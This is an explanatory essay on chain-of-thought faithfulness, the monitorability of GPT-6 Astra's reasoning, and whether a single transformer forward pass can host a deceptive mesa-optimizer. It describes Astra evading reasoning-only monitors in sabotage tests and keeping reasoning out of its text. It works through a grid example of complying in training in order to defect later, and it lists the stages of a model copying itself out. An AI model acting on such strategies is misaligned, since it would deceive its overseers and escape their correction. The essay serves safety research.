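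One test used sequences of shuffles of five objects, restricted to the 60 shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer that doesn't write out intermediate results can do no better on long sequences than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60 (1.7%). Small transformers that wrote out the running result solved every length up to 128 perfectly. When filler replaced that text, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

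Models trained to answer without writing out steps could still follow the start of a sequence. Two-layer models tracked about 8 shuffles, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Short sequences therefore don't need written steps, although the task as a whole does.

On mathematics benchmarks, where nobody knows the ceiling, the losses were also large. He and colleagues tested four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Filler lowered their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder American competition.

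He and colleagues also cut the text short. The table gives Qwen3-32B's results on the 2024 AIME problems:

| Share of the text kept | Answer already stated in the kept part | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 13% |
| 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 75% | 68% | 60% |

The model rarely answered correctly when its text was cut off before the answer appeared. If it had computed the answer before it began writing and hadn't needed the text, cutting the text should have lowered its accuracy much less.

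Shuffling the finished sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Once they were written, the model only had to find the one that stated the answer, so the order of the steps matters mainly while the model is writing them.

These experiments show that the models depended on their written text, but not that the text was necessary for solving the tasks. He and colleagues included another task with 60 possible answers, which a fixed number of layers can solve for sequences of any length. Small transformers without written steps still got only 25% of the longest sequences right, because they hadn't learned that method in training. A large drop can also occur because reasoning models rarely have to answer from filler.

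### Text as decoration

In Kurtulush's tests, written reasoning hardly helped with questions that mainly required knowledge. The model could usually have given the same answer without writing an explanation, so the explanation may not contribute to the answer.

Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what led to the answer. It can be unfaithful even when the model needed to write it out to reach the answer. Suppose a prompt hints that the answer is 42, and the model writes a long calculation that ends at 42. The model may not have been able to do the calculation in one pass, but the text may never mention that the hint determined the result. Noticing a hint takes a single lookup, which fits easily into a forward pass, so the argument from serial depth doesn't show that the model will write the hint down.

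*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that written reasoning often leaves out the real reasons for an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes similar cases in two of its tests. A change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change.

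### The written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures monitorability, or how well a second model can work out from the written reasoning what the first model did and why. Astra's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing, and left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, most of the gap disappeared. The company concludes that Astra seems to have both less tendency and less need to put its reasoning into words.

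OpenAI also tested how well the models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rates were

- GPT-5.5: 1.7%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 16.1%
- GPT-6 Astra: 60.9%

Two examples from the system card show why control over the written reasoning matters more for some tasks than for others. In one, Astra was asked to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Recalling a name fits into one forward pass, so Astra didn't need the text to answer. In the other, it was given a physics problem and told to alternate capital and small letters. It alternated the letters, but the text still contained the formula and the intermediate results.

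A model could in principle encode its reasoning in innocent-looking text. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can do this when a task requires written reasoning, and takes this as evidence that the risk of Astra evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. This is less reassuring as the range of such tasks grows, and OpenAI reports that the range is much wider for Astra than for earlier models.

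In another test, OpenAI told the models to carry out a sabotage task without being noticed. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only the reasoning, particularly when the instructions listed the steps. This fits the argument from depth, because a model that is given a plan has less to work out in writing. When a monitor built for the test could also see the model's actions, Astra almost never evaded it.

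OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That control increased during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. Outsiders can't check this. Many of the test prompts also explicitly instructed the model to evade its monitors, so the tests measure Astra's ability to evade them more than its tendency to do so.

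### A planner spread over many passes

Writing also changes where a planner can be. Take the walk to the station again, with the bridge, the church and the market on the way. A model can write the best remaining time from each place, starting with the places nearest the station:

- market: 5 minutes
- church: 3
- bridge: the smaller of 9 and 3 + 5, so 8
- home: the smaller of 2 + 8 and 4 + 3, so 7, by the church

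Dynamic programming solves a large problem by combining the stored answers to smaller ones. Feng and colleagues proved that transformers can solve a broad class of dynamic programming problems by writing out the steps.

Over the course of the text, the model compares the possible routes by their predicted times and picks the quickest, so the process as a whole is a planner. But no single pass has to do the whole search. To write "by the church", the model only needs to add up and compare two totals, using numbers that earlier passes worked out. The weights contain a procedure for writing one line, which the model applies to the state of the search recorded in the text.

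Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to do a search of this kind. Given a random map of 5 to 35 places joined by one-way roads, the models had to decide whether a route existed between two of them. They learned to write out a breadth-first search, which lists every place one step from the start, then every place two steps away, and so on. Models that wrote out the search were always right, while models without it did no better than chance except on very small maps.

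Writing also reduces the width a model needs, because the model can prune a game tree one branch at a time. With the best move order, pruning leaves only 1,799 final positions to evaluate in a tree four moves deep. At 20 tokens per position, the search would take about 36,000 tokens.

Someone who reads such a search one line at a time may see only harmless arithmetic, because the plan is visible only across many lines. Similarly, He and colleagues point out that an automatic grader reading the text in one pass can check it only if each step follows from the prompt and a few earlier steps by a short computation. If the text skips a long stretch of serial work, the grader would have to redo that work.

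A model probably learns this kind of planning more from reinforcement learning than from predicting finished documents. Worked solutions in ordinary text can teach it to write each line, but reinforcement learning on its own reasoning rewards the whole process for reaching a good result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the reasoning then also serves a purpose other than resembling human writing, so it may become harder to read if developers scale up this training.

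A search written out in text can leave out part of the planning. If a model has 30 possible moves and writes out and compares only three, it may have ruled out the other 27 inside a single forward pass, without explaining why.

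## Whether shallow search is enough for a mesa-optimizer

A model that discards 27 of its 30 possible moves without writing out its reasoning may be applying a learned rule of thumb, or it may be running a short search by a criterion of its own. It is a mesa-optimizer only in the second case. A forward pass limits how long such a search can be, so the worry about mesa-optimizers applies to search within one pass only if a short search is enough to raise it.

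### What makes a network an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below"), and the objective it uses to score options is its mesa-objective.

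Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal workings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. The same is true of a network that plays excellent chess without searching. The definition sets no minimum number of candidates or plan length, so a network that adds up the minutes for each route to the station and uses the totals to choose its output is an optimizer, even though the sums take only a few steps.

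Even a very short search can serve the wrong objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent rewarded in training for reaching the doors in a set of mazes where all the doors are red. The agent may learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things. Either search earns full reward in training, but an agent that searches for red things would fail in mazes where the doors are blue.

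Simulating a planner isn't enough to make a model a mesa-optimizer. A model that predicts the woman's next turn may compare the routes by her travel time, but it uses the result to predict a word. It doesn't choose its own outputs by whether they help her catch the train. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about optimizers could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. This is plausible, but it leaves open what the system would optimize for.

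### The inferences that deception needs

The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer performs well in training only because this protects a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it:

- The objective extends beyond the next update to the network's weights.
- The network represents the fact that training selects for some objective, and roughly what that objective is.
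- The network expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

In the toy example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Only the first two of the five runs are training. If the agent goes to B during training, an update makes it go to A in every later run.

go to B in the first run: 1 visit to B

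go to A twice, then to B: 3 visits to B

Complying in training is the better choice by the agent's own objective. A rough count of the steps behind this choice, where each step needs the result of an earlier one, looks like this:

| What the agent needs | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|
| The objective: visits to B count | 1 lookup |
| A model of training: this is a training run, and training rewards A | 2 lookups, if the facts are already stored |
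| The inference that complying serves the objective: going to B brings an update, the update changes later runs, and so B gets one visit | 3 |
| The choice between one visit and three | 1 comparison |

The network can work out the consequences of complying at the same time as those of going to B, so the total is about seven steps. The example favors the agent in one respect by assuming that it already has all these facts. GPT-6 Astra followed ten lookups in a row without error when the facts were in the prompt, but it got only a fifth of its answers right on a six-step question whose facts it had to recall. A chain of seven steps therefore seems feasible for a current model if the prompt describes the situation, but doubtful if the model has to recall every part of it.

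A multi-stage project is much harder to plan. To copy itself to computers outside the company that runs it, for example, a model would have to get hold of passwords, move a very large file without anyone noticing, and find a way to pay for hardware. Each stage would depend on how the last one went and how people reacted. Deciding to comply requires no such planning, because complying just means doing the assigned task well, which the model has already learned in training. Limited search depth therefore makes it harder to plan a defection, but it hardly stops a model from hiding an objective until an opportunity arises.

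Deception takes extra computation, because the network has to look for opportunities to defect as well as do its task. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a limit on computation to favour an honest network, though they add that the extra burden could be small on complex tasks. It could be smaller still in a transformer, where two circuits can work side by side in the same layers, so deception would mainly require more width.

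The first condition, an objective that extends across updates, is a bigger obstacle and has nothing to do with depth. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would produce such an objective. They think the most plausible case is a task in which actions in one episode affect later episodes. Predicting finished documents is not such a task, because a prediction has no effect on the next document.

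### Whether a fixed pass can hold an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated the depth objection. They expected limits on running time to favor heuristics worked out during training, and they speculated that the shallowest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. They also expected networks that can save intermediate results, such as recurrent ones, to be more likely to become optimizers.

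In *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Millidge similarly doubted that a powerful optimizer could fit into a fixed-length pass without recurrence or branching. Millidge warned that larger networks or better architectures could change this assessment, and looping is one such change.

The reader who replied that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires said recurrence seems necessary because people think of optimization as graph search. The reader argued that the range of feedforward networks is large enough that one of them might be a direct optimizer. Path doubling, which finds routes without recurrence, supports this reply for small problems. But Millidge's claim was about *powerful* optimizers, and wide game trees still can't be searched this way.

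The same reader added that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they probably do something close to search. This argument is weaker because, as another reader pointed out, training at such a scale could produce heuristics that look goal-directed but involve no search.

The word "search" is hard to apply to a network. An attention layer scores many positions and favours the best matches, so it might count as search under a literal definition. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define. Some alignment researchers think that asking whether a transformer "truly" does mesa-optimization has no useful answer. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who relies on judgments shaped by years of slower analysis. They expect to find a tangle of heuristics containing fragments of search, but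 no separate search module. If they are right, a language model should use different circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, even though one tree search could handle both. They would rather ask how far ahead a network can plan, which is a matter of degree.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses "search" for any method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. By this standard, the number of candidates a network considers hardly matters. A network that could apply the same procedure to any goal would qualify even if it considered very few options, but comparing many walking routes would not count as search if the network could do nothing else.

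Abram Demski divides the possibilities differently, into mesa-search and mesa-control. A searcher evaluates candidates and returns the best. A controller steers towards a target without comparing candidates, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a room colder than its setting. The forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* concedes that training may still produce controllers. Controllers need very little depth, since each correction can be a single comparison with the target, but a long series of corrections can have large effects.

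A plain controller would fail in the grid example, though, because it would head straight for B in the first run. To go to A first, it would need either to predict what the update will do or to have learned a rule that produces the same behavior. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski gives reasons to think the critical distinction may be whether a model represents its objective separately from its model of the world and combines the two to plan. This distinction fits the grid example well, because the agent has to apply one fixed objective to the predicted results of two different actions.

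### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Researchers have found one kind of optimization inside transformers, and some of them call it mesa-optimization. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest ones, each item is a fixed multiple φ of the one before (they used lists of numbers and a matrix in place of φ). The network has to estimate φ afresh for every sequence. Their hypothesis was that it does so by reducing the error on the items it has already seen:

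L(φ) = ½ Σ (next item − φ × current item)², summed over the pairs so far

In the sequence 8, 4, 2, for example, φ is 0.5 and the next item is 1. Gradient descent starts from a guess, such as φ = 0, and moves it in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L at 0 is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40. With a step size of 0.01, the new guess is 0.4, and the prediction is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

An attention layer without the softmax can produce the same number directly. The current item, 2, serves as the query, the earlier items serve as keys, and the item that followed each of them serves as its value:

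0.01 × [(2 × 8) × 4 + (2 × 4) × 2] = 0.01 × (64 + 16) = 0.8

So one layer can carry out one step of gradient descent at every position in parallel. A second step would bring the guess to 0.48 and the prediction to 0.96. Stacking such layers is slower than ordinary repeated gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues built a different scheme for deeper networks. Most of its layers transform the data, and a single step then brings φ close to its best possible value.

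The single-layer construction needs each position to hold both its own item and the previous one, but the input supplies only one item per position. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore predicted that a trained network would learn to pair adjacent items. In a seven-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention, a probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer.

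Training a one-layer network without the softmax provably leads to one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition. Otherwise the network generally learns something else. Even when it learns the step, it reproduces the pattern of the data only under a stronger condition.

Von Oswald and colleagues borrowed the term "mesa-optimizer" to stress that the network learns the procedure through training. The term partly fits, because Hubinger and colleagues count any algorithm that searches for better parameters as an optimizer. But this network adjusts descriptions of the sequence to reduce its error on items that have already appeared. It never predicts what would happen after it outputs 0.8, or compares the effects of 0.8 with those of another output. The agent on the grid has to make both the prediction and the comparison for its two corners.

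These results weaken the claim that layers without recurrence can't optimize, but they aren't evidence of planning over actions. Millidge cited earlier work on linear regression in language models as a possible example of a mesa-optimizer within a forward pass.

### Choosing among a few abstract options

A tree of chess moves is wide because it lists every legal move. Someone deciding whether to accept a job compares two or three options without considering each sentence of the reply. A network could likewise search over broad courses of action, such as finishing a task as instructed, finishing it while weakening a safety check, or stopping to ask. Three options at each of two stages give nine outcomes to evaluate, compared with 810,000 for four moves of chess.

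According to *Searching for Search*, compressing the options this way makes good ones a larger share of the candidates. It also makes the search harder to detect, because the candidates may be pointers to concepts inside the network that look nothing like a list of moves or sentences.

If a network searches like this, its activations should contain several courses of action before it writes the first word, each with an estimate of its result. Raising the estimate for one course should make the network switch to it. The experiments on rhymes found competing words but no such estimates. The network should also do badly when the best course isn't among the broad options it has learned.

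The best objection is that shallow search would add little to learned heuristics. The heuristics would have to propose the options and estimate where each leads, leaving only the final comparison to search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that when a network is limited to perhaps 50 serial steps, using computation to compare candidates leaves less for running a better heuristic. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

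A simple model from Hubinger and colleagues shows when even a small search is worth its cost. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible policies, and they assume that training must prepare the network for *N* situations that each need a different policy:

bits per situation = (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Here *P* is the total number of bits training supplies, *x* is the number the network's own search adds in each situation, and *f*(*x*) is the number training uses to build that search. Picking the best of eight options adds 3 bits. Suppose training supplies 10 million bits and building the search uses 2 million. With 10 million situations, heuristics alone provide 1 bit per situation, while heuristics plus search provide 0.8 + 3 = 3.8. With 10,000 situations, heuristics alone provide 1,000 bits per situation, and adding the search lowers this to 803.

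So a search over eight options could be worthwhile if a network meets an enormous variety of situations. This conclusion comes from what Hubinger and colleagues call a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that no heuristic helps in more than one situation. Real heuristics do, so they compare better with search than they do in the model.

The objection also has little bearing on danger. On the grid, the agent only compares one visit with three, but that comparison determines what it does in training. The quality of the estimates matters more. The estimates come from past experience, and a network that is about to defect for the first time has no experience of how defecting turns out.

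### Conclusions reached during training

If a network's weights already contain the conclusion that complying serves its objective, the network may not need to work this out during a forward pass. Training involves vastly more computation than any single pass. Hubinger and colleagues describe how gradient descent could build up knowledge of the training objective piece by piece, because each piece slightly improves the network's score. People have also published the argument for deceptive alignment, so a language model may have learned it directly from their text.

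The result would be a rule such as "in anything that looks like training, do what earns a good score", which takes a step or two to apply. A network that follows such a rule isn't searching by the strict definition, but it might fail in similar ways to one that is. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggests this may be true of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero's policy network learned to imitate the outcome of a search.

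This explanation predicts that behaviour will follow familiar cues even when the consequences change. Suppose researchers changed the grid so that going to B in training no longer led to an update, and told the agent so. An agent that computes the consequences would go to B immediately, while one with a stored rule would keep going to A. The explanation also predicts that a network with too few layers to work out the reason for the rule would still follow it.

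However, there is no obvious reason why training would store this conclusion together with a hidden objective. An honest network and a deceptive one get the same score for complying, so the score does not favour the deceptive one. Training also cannot teach the network when to defect, because it would penalize any defection it detected. The simplest stored rule that can explain good behaviour in training is to do the task, which requires no hidden objective.

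Reinforcement learning on written reasoning weakens this objection somewhat. If a model once writes that it should comply to avoid modification, and then gets a high score, the update makes both the answer and the reasoning before it more likely. With repetition, a shortcut might replace the written argument. In that case, the conclusion would have first appeared in text, where developers could have seen it.

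### Rebuilding a plan at every token

A model could carry out a long plan by working out only the next move in each forward pass, using the text so far to determine how much it has already done. A walker without a map can reach a church in the same way, by taking the street that leads towards the steeple at each corner. The model's weights stay the same between passes, so each pass is likely to favour the same goal.

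In the discussion of *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, a commenter points out that when planning for physical systems, small prediction errors grow quickly, so a plan fixed in advance soon becomes useless. In practice, planning agents in reinforcement learning recompute the plan at every step and act only on its first part. The commenter argues that responding to feedback matters most over a long period.

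A model that plans like this should recover quickly from interruptions because it doesn't depend on a stored plan. If someone deletes a file halfway through a task, the next pass starts from the new situation. But the model should lose track of its place in the task when the text no longer shows its progress. Researchers could test this by removing the signs of progress while leaving the instructions in place.

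But repeated passes let a model act for longer without letting it search further ahead in any single pass. Each pass has only its own layers to compute whatever the text and the stored results from earlier positions don't supply. The model can therefore follow a plan for thousands of tokens if each step looks sensible on its own. If the first step makes sense only because of something 30 steps later, no pass can work this out by searching ahead, and the model needs a heuristic or written notes.

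Millidge raised the possibility that an optimizer could form across several passes by hiding extra information in the tokens it writes, but thought this would probably be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction. The hidden information would also have to fit the visible text, which leaves little room for a detailed plan.

This explanation fits mesa-control better than mesa-search, since making a good correction at each step may not involve comparing candidates. If forward passes compared a few abstract options and then resumed the chosen one at every token, the two mechanisms together would be closer to the optimizer Hubinger and colleagues describe than either alone.

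### The dispute over minutes of unwritten thought

The estimate that Astra can do 15 to 40 minutes' worth of human work without written reasoning started an argument over whether this is enough to be dangerous. One commenter thought even four minutes would be more than enough, because in that time a person can ask whether they want to escape and which harmless-looking actions would let them explore ways out. The commenter added that a model can repeat such thoughts any number of times during a long task, and that Astra's control over its written reasoning could keep them from appearing there.

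A second commenter thought monitoring could still work if the companies were moderately competent and the estimates were accurate, not the result of a model hiding its ability. In that case, the commenter thought, 15 to 60 minutes would be too short for a model to do real long-term planning, evade good monitors, or copy itself out. But the commenter doubted the companies would be that competent and was very worried about the trend, since a longer horizon and better planning might soon make oversight impossible even with good safeguards.

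Both commenters treat the horizon as free thinking time, but a model can reach a long horizon by reading quickly or recalling facts. The number of steps a thought requires is a better guide. Answering "Would this action look harmless?" takes a few inferences, and so does choosing to comply on the grid, so the first commenter's worry would hold even for a model with a horizon well below four minutes. The second commenter's examples all have many stages. Astra still fails most sudokus when it has to answer immediately, which suggests that it would have trouble working out projects like these without notes.

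The point about repetition is harder to assess. A thousand separate thoughts of a few steps each don't amount to one thought of several thousand steps, but they can build on each other if the model saves a file or changes a setting and finds the result later. A monitor can inspect those effects, but it has to recognize their purpose even when each change looks harmless by itself.
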